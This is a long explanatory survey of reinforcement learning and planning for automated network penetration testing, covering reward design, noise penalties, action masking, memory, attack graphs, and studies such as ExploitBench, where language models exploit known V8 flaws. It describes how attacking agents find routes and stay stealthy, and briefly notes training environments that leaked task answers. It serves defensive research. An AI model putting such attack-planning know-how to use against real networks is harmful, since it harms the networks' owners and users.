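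The simplest form of Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table. It is fast, but the agent cannot apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs an estimate for every action. Two additions keep its training stable. The agent stores past steps in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them, so that it does not train on a run of near-identical situations. It also uses a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, to compute the targets it trains toward, so the targets do not shift with every correction.

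Schwartz gave each method two minutes on a laptop. On three networks of 16 machines, the table-based agent with the $\varepsilon$ rule completed more than 230,000 episodes and the DQN only about 4,000 to 4,600, yet all the methods came close to the best possible score. The DQN was the only one to solve every test run. However, an agent that moved at random also solved 97 percent of the runs on the simplest network, though it needed far more actions, so the success rate alone is a weak measure of learning here. When Schwartz raised the number of exploits on an 18-machine network, the DQN did about as badly as random play, while the table-based agent stayed near the optimum. He blamed this partly on the time limit, since a longer action list makes the neural network larger and slower.

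DQN did worse in a later study. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) trained 384 DQN agents with different settings on two versions of a small network that differed only in the order of the machines. DQN could solve a single version, but none of the 384 agents reached an acceptable score on two. A3C, which trains several copies of an agent in parallel, learned all 24 orderings of each of three networks. Swapping two machines changes most of the numbers in NASim's observation, so DQN's failure may have as much to do with how NASim encodes a network as with the learning method.

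Most recent work on attacking agents uses proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly and trains a second output to estimate $V(s)$, the return the agent can usually expect from a situation. The advantage, $A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice in that situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

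Large changes made on the basis of a few lucky episodes can ruin a policy, so PPO limits them. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. An action that had a probability of 10 percent therefore gains nothing from rising beyond 12 percent in one round of updates. Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAS*, used this limit. In each round their agents took 8 steps in each of 128 parallel simulations, learned from those 1,024 steps in three passes, and then collected new ones. A full training run had 20,000 rounds, or about 20 million actions.

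### How the reward picks the attack

Schwartz defined the attacker's reward as the value of any newly captured machine minus the cost of the action. In the four-machine network, let each action cost 1, let the discount factor be 0.9, and let the episode end when the database falls. The credential route (search the laptop, connect to the file server, search it, connect to the database) is then worth

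$$-1 + 0.9\,(10-1) + 0.9^2\,(-1) + 0.9^3\,(100-1) \approx 78.5.$$

For the web-server route, start from the moment the agent owns the web server. It still has to search the server and connect to the database, which is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 99 = 88.1$. Each remote attempt before that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the agent collects 20 and moves on. If it fails, the agent is back where it was, one step later. The value $V$ of the whole route therefore satisfies

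$$V = -1 + \tfrac12\,(20 + 0.9 \times 88.1) + \tfrac12\,(0.9\,V),$$

which gives $V \approx 88.4$. A well-trained agent will attack the web server.

Remote attacks are often noisy, meaning they are likely to set off an alarm. Schwartz noted that the cost of an action can stand for time, money or the chance of detection. If the designer adds a cost of 15 for each remote attempt, the value of the web-server route falls to about 61.2, and the same algorithm on the same network learns to steal the credential instead. The web-server and credential routes are worth the same when the extra cost is about 5.5. With the extra cost at 15, trying the web server once and stealing the credential if that fails is worth about 69, so it doesn't help much.

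The route an agent discovers therefore depends on the noise penalty that someone chose. Both routes are in the network from the start, but a single trained agent normally shows the one its penalty favours. Training several agents with different noise penalties is a better way to find both.

The comparison between the routes also depends on the value assigned to the web server and the success rate of the remote attack. If the web server were worth 10, like the file server, its route would be worth 79.4, so nearly all of that route's lead over the credential route comes from the designer's opinion that the web server is more valuable. If the remote attack worked one time in five instead of one in two, the web server route would be worth 67.4, and the agent would choose the credential route even without a penalty for noise.

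The calculation also assumes that a failed attack may work on the next try, which is doubtful. Becker and colleagues dropped this assumption from their version of NASim and allowed only success probabilities of 0 and 1. If the web server is vulnerable in half of all episodes and secure in the rest, and there is no penalty for noise, the agent should try the remote attack once and switch to the credential if that fails. This plan is worth about 84, but to follow it the agent has to keep track of whether it has already tried the remote attack.

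A fixed penalty for noise models a defender only crudely. In a real network, suspicion builds up, so the tenth odd connection may matter more than the first. Hassan and colleagues built a simulator, DYNAS, in which each machine has a detection level that rises with the attacker's activity and triggers a response at a threshold. They argue that an agent cannot learn stealth if it is penalized for something it cannot observe, so their agent sees each machine's detection level and threshold. This argument is too strong for a fixed penalty, which an agent can learn from experience, as the two routes show. It is more convincing for a level that accumulates, because the agent needs to know how close it is to the threshold. Few intruders could see these values, but Hassan and colleagues justify the choice by comparing the agent to an authorized tester, who often gets such access.

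Other designs reward or penalize more kinds of event. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) gives the attacker 100 points for a successful exploit and deducts 80 for hitting a trap, 0.125 for a scan and 0.25 for an exploit attempt. If an attempt could end only in success or in a trap, the agent should try it whenever the chance of success is above about 45 percent. The penalty for scanning is so small that the agent has little reason to skip scans. How closely the agent's caution resembles a real intruder's depends on whether the harm from hitting a trap is really four-fifths of the value of a break-in.

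C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* gives the attacker one of three goals: control, disruption or discovery. The reward is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties, and the weights depend on the goal. An agent trained for control tries to own as many machines as possible, and its reward favours stealing credentials, moving laterally and gaining higher privileges. An agent trained for disruption is rewarded for shutting machines down. An agent trained for discovery finishes only when it has found every reachable machine and has collected and removed the data on each one. These three agents could take quite different routes through the same network.

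### Rare rewards and long action lists

Until an agent happens to find something valuable, it has little to learn from except penalties for its actions. In a 2021 example from Microsoft, an agent that chose actions at random needed about 500 steps in one run to take over a small practice network. Many of its attempts failed because a firewall blocked them or a credential was wrong. People playing for the first time needed about 50 operations on average, and the best possible solution takes about 20.

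Microsoft then tried several learning algorithms on a second toy network. Q-learning gradually reached human level, while some of the others were still performing poorly after 50 episodes. Microsoft pointed out that because the networks never changed, an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Becker and colleagues saw this in early tests. Agents trained on a single network stopped scanning because they had already learned where the weaknesses were, and each scan lowered their score by a point.

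When rewards are rare, designers can add small ones for each machine the agent discovers or captures. This speeds up learning but also steers the agent towards the route the designer had in mind. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared sparse rewards with more detailed ones for defending agents, using two simulators and 25 training runs per setting. In the simpler simulator, a sparse reward that gave +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all of them were did better than detailed rewards that penalised each compromised machine. A reward that consisted only of the penalty for losing every machine did worst. The paper concludes that sparse rewards work if they match the goal and the agent encounters them often.

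An attacking agent that is rewarded only for reaching the database has to find a complete attack path by chance before it receives any reward, whereas a defender starts with a clean network and can be rewarded on the first step. Some researchers therefore give attackers extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations or for behaving differently from earlier attackers.

Another approach is to begin with an easier task. Hassan and colleagues trained their agents on networks of more than 80 machines with intrusion detection, unreliable scans, services that disappear, and actions that time out. When all of these were active from the beginning, the three simpler types of agent earned negative returns on all four networks. Hassan and colleagues suggest that heavy early penalties lead such agents to end their episodes early, before finding anything, but in their results these agents mostly ran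 to the 400-step limit and captured almost nothing.

The team then left the defences off for the first 30 percent of training, ran them at low intensity for the next 30 percent and raised the difficulty for the rest. With this staged training, every type of agent earned positive returns on every network. On the reference network, one type went from capturing about 2 sensitive machines per episode to about 30. The team's own design, in which one part of the agent sets subgoals and another carries them out, earned positive returns with or without the staged training and gained much less from it.

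Long action lists make rare rewards harder to find. CyberBattleSim's default limits allow more than 85,000 connections, and C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation* adds a choice of outcome to every attack, so one weakness can appear on the list several times. Designers can mask invalid actions, or let the agent try them and penalize it. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in 2020 in a simple strategy game where workers gather resources. On the smallest map, an agent with a well-chosen penalty matched the masked agent's score of 40. On the three larger maps, the masked agent still scored 40, but the penalized agent never scored above 1 with any penalty setting. On the largest map, a random choice of which unit to move was valid only about once in 290 attempts.

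Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why training without a mask can go so wrong. An action that is invalid in every situation the agent has visited keeps losing probability. All situations share the same neural network, so the action also loses probability in places the agent has never reached, including the one place where it is needed. For a simplified type of policy, the authors prove that the probability on first arrival is at most

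$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the suppression that has built up during training. With 68 actions and $K = 3$, the agent would choose the crucial action less than 0.08 percent of the time, compared with about 1.5 percent for random choice.

They tested this in computer games, where the affected action was typically one like descending a staircase. The final connection to the database is a similar action. It is invalid until the agent has found the connection string and owns a server that can reach the database, so it fails repeatedly early in training. If the same thing happens in network simulators, unmasked agents will be worst at attacks that depend on a rare combination of conditions, which are the ones a defender is most likely to have overlooked.

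An agent trained with a mask can do much worse without it. On the largest map, the score of Huang and Ontañón's agent dropped from 40 to about 17 when they removed the mask after training. Zabounidis and colleagues also trained their network to predict which actions are valid, and their agent scored 43.2 with its own predictions and 43.9 with the true mask. An attacking agent can work out much of the mask from its records of the machines it owns and the credentials it has found, but it is less likely to know that a password it found has since expired.

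### Remembering what it has found

A policy network that sees only the latest observation cannot recall a password it found earlier. CyberBattleSim avoids this problem with its credential cache, and Becker and colleagues, who added credentials to NASim, stored each one as a number in the machine's row. In both cases the designer built in a record of the credentials, so the agent only has to read it.

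Simon and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to remember what it has found. Their simulator, StochNASim, extends NASim and has no credentials, so the agents had to remember scan results. Each observation shows only what the last action revealed. If the agent scans one machine for its operating system and then scans another, the first result no longer appears. A service that a scan has shown to be absent also looks the same as one the agent has never checked.

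The simulator generates a new network for every episode, with five to eight machines and a new selection of operating systems, services and processes. The agent has to gain full control of two sensitive machines. It chooses from 96 actions, 12 for each of up to eight machines. A scan subtracts 1 from its reward, and an exploit or privilege escalation subtracts 3 and has a 90 percent chance of success if the target is vulnerable. Gaining full control of a sensitive machine adds 100.

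The team compared five versions of PPO:

- Plain PPO sees only the latest observation.
- PPO with frame stacking also sees a fixed number of earlier observations.
- PPO with augmented observations gets a running summary in which every fact stays visible once the agent has found it.
- PPO with an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory, has to learn what to retain.
- PPO with Transformer-XL can look back over a long stretch of earlier observations and learns which ones matter.

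Each version got 250 trials to find good settings and then five training runs of 5 million steps. The version with the running summary scored highest and levelled off first, after about 1 million steps. Transformer-XL levelled off after 2 million and the others after about 4 million. Plain PPO learned something but needed far more steps than the rest to finish an episode.

The agents with the summary, frame stacking or Transformer-XL ended up performing similarly, taking 15 to 20 steps per episode and earning between 140 and 180 points. But when the researchers examined the actions one by one, they found that the agents attacked differently. The agent with the summary scanned a machine first and picked an exploit that fitted. The Transformer-XL agent never scanned. It tried exploits in turn until one worked, then did the same with privilege escalations to gain full control. The frame-stacking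 agent also tried exploits one after another but used what it had found to choose the privilege escalation.

The points deducted for each action explain how brute force could do so well. With two operating systems and two services, there are four exploits to try on each machine. If only one fits and it never fails by chance, trying them in order takes 2.5 steps on average and loses 7.5 points. Scanning for the operating system and the service and then using the right exploit takes three steps and loses 5 points. This matches the similar step counts and brute force's lower score. With 20 exploits, brute force would take 10.5 steps on average, and with a realistic penalty for noise it would probably lose even in the small network. A defender who saw only the scores would not know that one agent had chosen its exploits carefully while the other had tried them one after another.

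Redrawing the networks made the agent much better at attacking new ones. In a separate test, the team trained the summary version on four fixed networks. It scored 195 on those but failed badly on 100 new ones, whereas the agent trained on redrawn networks scored 167 on both sets. Redrawing did not rule out all memorizing. All versions except the LSTM did best on networks of seven machines, and the team suspects this is because the generator always puts the seventh machine in a predictable place.

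Simon and colleagues conclude that this task does not need an elaborate memory, and their evidence is good for networks of up to eight machines. The summary works because only the agent changes anything in StochNASim, so the facts it has found stay true. In a company where machines shut down and administrators update firewall rules during an attack, the summary would fill up with outdated entries. Simon and colleagues expect that agents will then have to learn what to remember, which the LSTM and Transformer-XL versions did poorly even on these small networks.

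## What can be new when the possible moves are fixed in advance

Every agent described so far chooses from an action list that somebody finished before training began. Whether such an agent can discover an unknown attack depends on what is unknown about it. The phrase covers four different things:

- A new target: the method is familiar, but nobody knew it would work on this network. For example, a forgotten password turns out to open a company's file server.
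- A new chain: specialists know every step, but nobody has put these steps together before.
- A new timing: the attacker makes familiar moves in an order, or at a pace, that gets past a particular defence.
- A new technique: the attacker uses a method or a software flaw that is in nobody's catalogue. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day.

A company can often deal with a new target or a new chain by changing a password or a firewall rule, but a new technique may threaten everyone who runs the same software. Researchers who study detectors also use "zero-day" more loosely. For them, it can cover attack families that security specialists had known about for years, like those Zaro left out of training.

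### The argument from the action list

The case against finding new techniques in an abstract simulator rests on three premises:

1. The designer writes every action, including the conditions under which it works and the effects it can have.
2. The simulator changes the network only by applying those effects.
3. The agent's policy only chooses which action comes next.

Every attack the agent carries out is therefore a sequence of actions from the list $A$, and an attack of $n$ steps belongs to $A^n$, the set of all sequences of that length. Training changes how likely each sequence is, but it adds none to the set. The four-machine network has 68 actions and therefore about 21 million sequences of four steps. A particular sequence may never have been examined, so the agent can still find a new target, chain or timing. A new technique would need a step that isn't in $A$, or an effect that isn't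 in the rules.

The kinds of novelty that the argument allows still depend on what the designer included. An agent can find a new target only if the simulated network copies a real one, because an invented network has no owner to warn. It can find a new timing only if the defence changes over time. Suppose a defender checks the file server every ten steps and evicts any intruder. After capturing the server, the red agent needs two more actions to search it and connect to the database. It has time for both if it arrives just after a check, but not if it arrives just before one. Without a defender in the simulator, the agent has no reason to learn this. If the action list has no "wait", the agent can delay only by doing something else, such as a pointless scan.

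A designer can also add an exploit for an imaginary flaw to the list of moves, such as one that always works against the web server. The agent can then show how far an intruder with that exploit would get. This helps with planning defences, but it doesn't test whether the flaw exists.

People can write rules without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules of chess take up a few pages, yet programs that started from the rules alone have found plans that surprised grandmasters. This is a good reason to expect new chains and timings from a simulator, and it shows that the designer need not already know every attack the simulator allows. However, the chess programs used only the moves in the rules, and an agent in a simulator is likewise limited to the actions its designer included. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, makes a similar distinction between two older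 methods. In an attack tree, a person writes down the known attacks and the computer works out their costs and chances of success, so the tree cannot reveal an unexpected attack. In the other method, the program combines individual actions itself, so it can find a combination that nobody foresaw.

Chess also differs from network security because a chess program works with the actual rules of the game, so a winning line it finds will win on any board. A simulator's rules only describe a real network, so an attack route that works in the simulator is a prediction that somebody still has to check. Hicks and colleagues note that chess fits reinforcement learning with little alteration, whereas network defence is not a single well-defined task.

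The argument still holds if the simulator has a bug, provided the second premise refers to the effects that the code produces, whatever the designer meant to write. Suppose a programming mistake makes every machine accept any credential. The agent could then open the web server with the file server's password, which nobody intended. It would have found a real flaw, but in the simulator's code, which the company's web server doesn't run. Unintended shortcuts are common in training environments of all kinds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environments during one training run, and some of the environments had leaked the answers to their tasks.

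If the designer copies a company's actual firewall rules into the simulation and those rules contain a gap, a route through the gap is a real finding about that company's network.

### Searching the same combinations without learning

New attack chains come from combining listed actions, and a program can search those combinations without learning anything. Researchers have run such searches since the late 1990s. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) described combinations of exploits as the typical way into a network.

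If each of $n$ machines is either under the attacker's control or not, a full attack graph has to cover $2^n$ states, about a million for 20 machines and a trillion for 40. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) cites a 2005 survey in which most attack-graph algorithms could handle only networks of fewer than 20 machines.

The problem becomes far smaller under the assumption of monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. The program then doesn't have to check every combination of captured machines. It keeps a single list of what the attacker has, adds everything the available actions can reach from there, and repeats until the list stops growing. In the four-machine network, the first pass adds the web server and the credential for the file server. The second adds the file server and the connection string, and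 the third adds the database. The fourth adds nothing, so the search is complete.

*A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) compares how fast different attack graphs grow with the number of machines, $n$. Graphs from two methods that list states grow as $2^n$, while those from two methods that assume monotonicity grow as $n^3$ and $n^2$. For 480 machines, $2^{480}$ has 145 digits, whereas $480^2$ is 230,400.

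A complete search can also show that a target is unreachable. If the database isn't on the final list, no combination of the listed actions reaches it. A learning agent can't show this, because it may miss a route even after a million episodes. But even a complete search covers only the model. Hoffmann warns against treating a network as safe because its model contains no attack, since no model captures a large, changing network exactly.

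Monotonicity also has drawbacks. *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* presents a method that scales well but tracks only "good" attack paths, so an analyst who relies on it may choose the wrong repairs. The assumption is false when a defender evicts the intruder or a failed exploit crashes its target. In a monotonic model the attacker never has a reason to hurry, which rules out most attacks that would be new because of their timing.

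### How planners find a route

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal instead of mapping every state. It starts from a description of the network, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and it explores the most promising steps first. Some planners judge which steps are promising by solving an easier version of the problem, in which any condition that becomes true stays true.

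Lucangeli Obes and colleagues connected two planners to a commercial penetration-testing tool, which could carry out the resulting plans on the target network. In March 2010 the tool's catalogue had almost 300 remote exploits. These became about 1,800 planning actions, because each exploit needed a separate version for every operating system it worked on. One planner found an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. Planning an attack that passed through 20 machines in turn, with more than 60 steps, took no more memory than planning a short one.

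On some networks, finding the best attack doesn't even require a planner. Hoffmann points out that if every action uses one captured machine to take over another, and there is a single target, the best attack is the shortest route through a graph. If exploits sometimes fail but attempts are independent, a route-finding algorithm can use the average number of attempts each action needs as its length. An agent that trains for millions of steps on such a network slowly approximates an answer that a standard algorithm computes exactly.

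Planners can also find attack chains that nobody has reported. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a system that looks for ways to gain administrator rights on a single machine. The team wrote 19 actions by hand, such as running a program or changing a file's permissions, and used a public catalogue to determine how an attacker could misuse each program on the machine. APEX found chains on 27 of 291 rented cloud machines, and the team counted nine of the chains as previously unreported. One of the nine combined two settings that each looked harmless. An ordinary user belonged to a group, and that group could edit a file controlling a more privileged program.

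This is good evidence that a short, fixed list of moves can produce new chains. APEX has no trained policy, so producing them doesn't require learning. The evidence that all nine would work in practice is weaker, because APEX doesn't execute the chains it proposes, although the team checked by hand the 12 that APEX found on five practice machines. APEX also can't find attacks outside its model, such as those on the core of the operating system.

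### Where planning fails and learning can help

Planning can fail because the problem is too large. Ying and colleagues generated 30 solvable artificial problems with between 500 and 3,000 objects, such as files and users, and allowed 30 minutes for each. An ordinary planner solved 17, but none with 2,500 or more objects. APEX solved 28, including 60 percent of the largest. It uses a planner only to list the valid actions at each step, keeps those that suit the current phase of the attack, and tries random sequences to decide which branches to explore further. The same kind of random search without the planner and phases solved only two. Size alone therefore doesn't justify reinforcement learning, since a better search may also solve a large problem.

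Planning is harder when information about the network is missing. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues used planners that required a full list of machines, services and connections in advance. A more realistic model assigns a probability to every configuration the network might have and updates these probabilities after each scan or failed exploit. With ten unknown yes-or-no facts about each machine, there are 1,024 possible configurations for one machine and more than a million for two. When Hoffmann and two co-authors tried this in 2012, they could not solve the full model for more than one machine, so they solved each machine separately and combined the results.

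A simpler model leaves out the configurations and gives each exploit a fixed chance of success. An attacker who keeps retrying therefore eventually gets in, as in the four-machine network. Hoffmann addresses this by allowing each exploit only once per target. That stops the retries, but the attacker still can't learn from a failed exploit whether a similar one will work.

A learning agent practises on many networks and learns what to do after each kind of observation, without working out the probability of every configuration. This helps when imitating an intruder who starts out knowing little, but it matters less for finding holes, because a network's owner can look up much of what an intruder would have to discover. However, Hoffmann notes that no one can keep track of the configuration of every machine in a large company, which is why the commercial tool scans the network before planning.

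Learning has its clearest advantage over planning when the defender reacts. A planner can handle a defender that checks the file server every ten steps, since the designer can add a clock to the description of the network. But if the defender is a neural network, its behaviour is hard to write as a list of preconditions and effects. A learning agent doesn't need that list and only has to play against the defender many times. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest for discovering new timings, whereas APEX assumes that the machine stays the same and the defender does nothing.

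For a known network with no active defender, learning is usually a worse choice than planning. It takes longer, offers no guarantee, and tends to settle on one route when a defender would like to see several. Learning is even harder to justify when researchers train an agent on a full attack graph they have already generated, because the graph contains every route the agent could find. Cody compares the agent's task to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the agent must pick out a few realistic attacks from a huge number of possible ones.

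Much of the early research gave up learning's main advantage over planning, which is that it can work without a full view of the network. In 11 of the 12 studies that Cody lists, the researchers modelled the network as fully visible to the agent. The obvious check on any attack path from such a study is whether a planner with the same action list would also have found it.

### Environments in which real code runs

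The argument from the action list assumes that a designer wrote the effect of every action. When an environment runs real software, the effects come from the software's own code, which may contain flaws that nobody knows about. To find them, the agent also needs freedom to try things that nobody listed, such as writing its own commands and inputs. An emulator that offers only a menu of known exploits runs real code but gives the agent little chance to find a new flaw.

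Even programs that experts write as exercises contain flaws they did not intend. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026) summarises a talk by David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. According to the summary, half of the hand-made problems in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic hacking systems, contained unknown flaws, and a later competition revealed 18 unintended bugs. The summary is second-hand and gives higher success rates for Brumley's own experiment than his paper does.

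Extra flaws complicate training because an agent rewarded for finding any flaw may keep returning to the easiest one. Brumley's team asks the agent for every flaw it can find, tests each submission by running it, and updates the answer key with any confirmed flaws it lacked. This procedure is unnecessary in a simulator whose designer wrote every weakness.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far language models can get in exploiting a known, real flaw. It used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and left its defences switched on. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. An automatic grader tested for up to 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not public, reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of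 the eight public models did so in the standard set-up, although GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when using OpenAI's own coding tool.

In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded with a method that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. No list of ready-made exploits would have included it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work out a new way to exploit a flaw. Because the researchers supplied all 41 flaws, it did not test whether a model can find unknown ones.

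Bugcrowd also sells training environments for that earlier step. In one type of task, a model has to find real vulnerabilities from source code without prior knowledge of them. The company doesn't give success rates for this task, but the design shows that the restriction on new techniques comes from the simulator's rules and action list rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Removing that restriction makes each attempt much more expensive. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per attempt, and an attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average. An agent that starts with random moves and needs millions of them can learn in a fast simulator like Schwartz's, but that many moves against V8 would cost too much. The models in *ExploitBench* could work within 300 turns because they had already learned a great deal about software.

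The two kinds of environment can also be used together. Once somebody finds a new flaw in real software, a designer can add it to a simulator's action list, and a planner or a learning agent can work out which machines it lets an attacker reach. According to *CVE2AP* (2026), most earlier planning research assumed that people would write these entries by hand. *CVE2AP* uses language models to generate them from descriptions of vulnerabilities. This makes the list quicker to extend, but someone still has to find each flaw first.

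## Experiments in finding new attack paths

Since 2020, several teams have trained agents to find attack paths and presented the results as discoveries. The agents chose from predefined moves, so at most they could find new chains of known steps, or known weaknesses in places where nobody had looked. The claims differ mainly in what each team counted as a path and what it compared its agent with.

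### Hidden routes and quiet exits

Security tools can miss an attack path that passes through something they don't model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Weakness Analysis of Cyberspace Configuration Based on Reinforcement Learning*, divided an organisation into physical, digital and cognitive domains and looked for attack paths that cross them. For example, an intruder might walk into an office, use a terminal that works only from that room, and read a password there that opens a server elsewhere. A program that models only network connections will miss this path because it doesn't include physical entry to the office.

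The agent starts with certain permissions and learns which actions gain it more permissions. It uses a modified form of deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network proposes an action and another estimates its value. The available actions change with the situation, so an added module converts an impossible proposal into a feasible one. The agent's replay memory also stores the impossible proposal with a huge negative reward, which teaches the agent to avoid it.

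Zhang and colleagues report that their agent found more hidden multi-domain paths in simulation than the baseline methods did. These chains would be new, but the agent probably found them in large part because of the wider model. Once somebody has described the doors and passwords as preconditions and effects, a planner can search the same combinations. The team also chose a policy without randomness for efficiency, which is an odd choice for finding hidden routes because, as they acknowledge, such policies explore less.

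The team then rates a network by the attack paths the agents find, averaged over attackers with different starting permissions. This rating also depends on how well the agents are trained, because poorly trained agents find few paths and make a weak network look safe.

*Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) looks for ways to get stolen data out of a network, whereas most studies look for ways in. The simulated company has 26 machines in nine subnets, with 39 sets of firewall rules. The red agent already controls the machine that holds the stolen data. To get the data out, it must gain full administrator rights on one of three machines connected to the internet. The agent's input describes the configuration of every machine.

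The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching an exit. It loses another 6 points for an exploit on a machine with a sign-in service, 4 on one with a data service, and 2 on one with only security or common services. The penalty for a scan is one point lower than for an exploit. These penalties represent the chance that defenders are watching, and the team raised and lowered them by 30 percent to see how the paths changed.

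However, the reward has a flaw that works against stealth. The agent also earns points for each machine it reaches, based on the public severity scores of the weakness it used. A weakness with a severity of 7.5 and an exploitability of 3.9 is worth 7.89 points. On a machine with only common services, the exploit and the step together subtract 3 points, and delaying the final 100 points by one step lowers their value by about 1 point. Not counting scans or failed attempts, the agent therefore gains nearly 4 points by taking over a machine it doesn't need.

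To list several paths, the team trains the agent to find the best exit, removes that exit and trains again. With three exits, this gives at most three paths, one to each. It cannot list two different routes to the same exit, so a defender who blocks the reported route may leave another open.

Cody and colleagues compared a baseline, the standard advantage actor-critic (A2C) method, with a version that splits the work between one agent that maps the network and another that chooses exploits. Each trained for 4,000 episodes of up to 3,000 steps. An earlier attempt with a deep Q-network had failed to converge on a policy. The team calls the results promising, but the baseline was also a learning agent, and a planner could have searched the same fully described network for efficient routes to each exit.

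### Rewarding curiosity and variety

An agent that maximises one fixed reward tends to repeat one attack. Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, wanted a range of attackers for defenders to train against. They combined PPO with a curiosity reward and a way of balancing several objectives.

The curiosity reward comes from random network distillation, which works as follows:

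1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights and never trains it. This target network, $f$, turns each observation into a list of numbers that is arbitrary but always the same for the same observation.
2. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output for observations the agent has already met.
3. After each action, the agent receives a bonus based on the predictor's error for the new observation $o'$, typically

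$$b = \lVert \hat f(o') - f(o') \rVert^2.$$

4. PPO calculates one advantage from the bonuses and another from the ordinary rewards, then uses both to update the policy.

In the four-machine network from the earlier sections, an agent that reads the database's connection string for the first time gets an observation unlike any it has had before. The predictor makes a large error, so the agent receives a bonus even though it hasn't yet reached the database. After many similar episodes, the predictor's error on this observation shrinks and so does the bonus, which gives the agent more reason to try something else.

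This method rewards an agent for finding things that are new to it, even if security specialists already know them. An agent's first use of a stolen password can earn as large a bonus as an attack chain that nobody has reported. Curiosity helps an agent search more widely, but somebody still has to check whether anything it finds is new to specialists.

Yang and Liu also discourage the agent from repeating itself. The agent counts the actions it has taken during the episode and combines this count with the policy's scores, using weights that depend on the current observation. An extra term in training penalises overlap between past and current choices. The aim is to copy human testers, who usually focus on a new machine or subnet once they get into it.

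So that it finds varied attacks, the agent receives two separate rewards, one for compromising the target in few actions and one for gaining higher privileges on many machines. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, but this can miss good attacks that balance the two goals. Suppose a fast attack scores 10 on speed and 0 on breadth, a broad attack scores 0 on speed and 10 on breadth, and a mixed attack scores 4 on both. If speed has weight $w$ and breadth has weight $1-w$, the three totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the mixed attack.

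Yang and Liu instead measure how far each attack falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best value found so far for each objective with a small margin. Their Chebyshev distance counts only the largest weighted shortfall:

$$D = \max_i \, w_i \, |V_i - z_i^*|$$

Here $V_i$ is the attack's value on objective $i$ and $z_i^*$ is the ideal value. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of one half, the fast attack and the broad attack each have a distance of 5. The mixed attack is preferred because its distance is smallest, at 3. Training with different weights can produce fast, broad and mixed attackers. The paper's printed update formula puts this distance in place of a quantity that PPO maximizes, so a working program presumably reverses the sign.

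The team compared the agent with DQN and two extensions of it on NASim networks of 8, 16 and 23 machines. Every method learned the best policy on the smallest network. On the 16-machine network, plain DQN failed to learn and one extension became unstable. The new agent was more stable than the Q-learning methods, especially on larger networks, but they settled on a policy faster. These comparisons don't show how much curiosity helped, because the other agents also used different learning algorithms.

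The team tested for variety in a modified version of the first CAGE challenge. They trained agents with many weights and plotted how many actions each agent needed to reach the target against how many accesses it gained. The Chebyshev agents offered better combinations of the two than agents trained on weighted sums.

That is good evidence of different trade-offs, but weaker evidence of different routes. Two agents that reach the target through separate parts of the network can have identical scores, and an agent can raise its breadth score by capturing a few extra machines along the same route. A defender would learn more from a count of distinct routes, which the study doesn't give.

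### Eighty percent of the paths in unseen networks

In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction* (2024), Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment of the University of Lorraine in France trained agents on many networks in a modified CyberBattleSim, then tested them on networks they had never encountered. With 1,500 steps per episode, the agents found about 80 percent of the attack paths in the new networks.

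The team made this possible by narrowing the agent's view. At any moment the agent considers one machine it owns, the source, and one it has discovered, the target. It chooses from 11 actions: three local attacks on the source, one remote attack on the target, three connections that each use a different port, and four moves that step forwards or backwards through the lists of owned and discovered machines. When it picks a port, the simulator tries every matching credential in the cache. The number of actions stays the same for any size of network, but the agent spends many steps moving through the lists of machines.

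The team generated 500 networks of 50 to 100 machines and sorted them into five groups by how easily an attacker could move around. It dropped the least connected group because those networks had no significant vulnerabilities. It used 60 percent of the networks in each remaining group for training, 20 percent for choosing the best version of the agent, and 20 percent for the final test.

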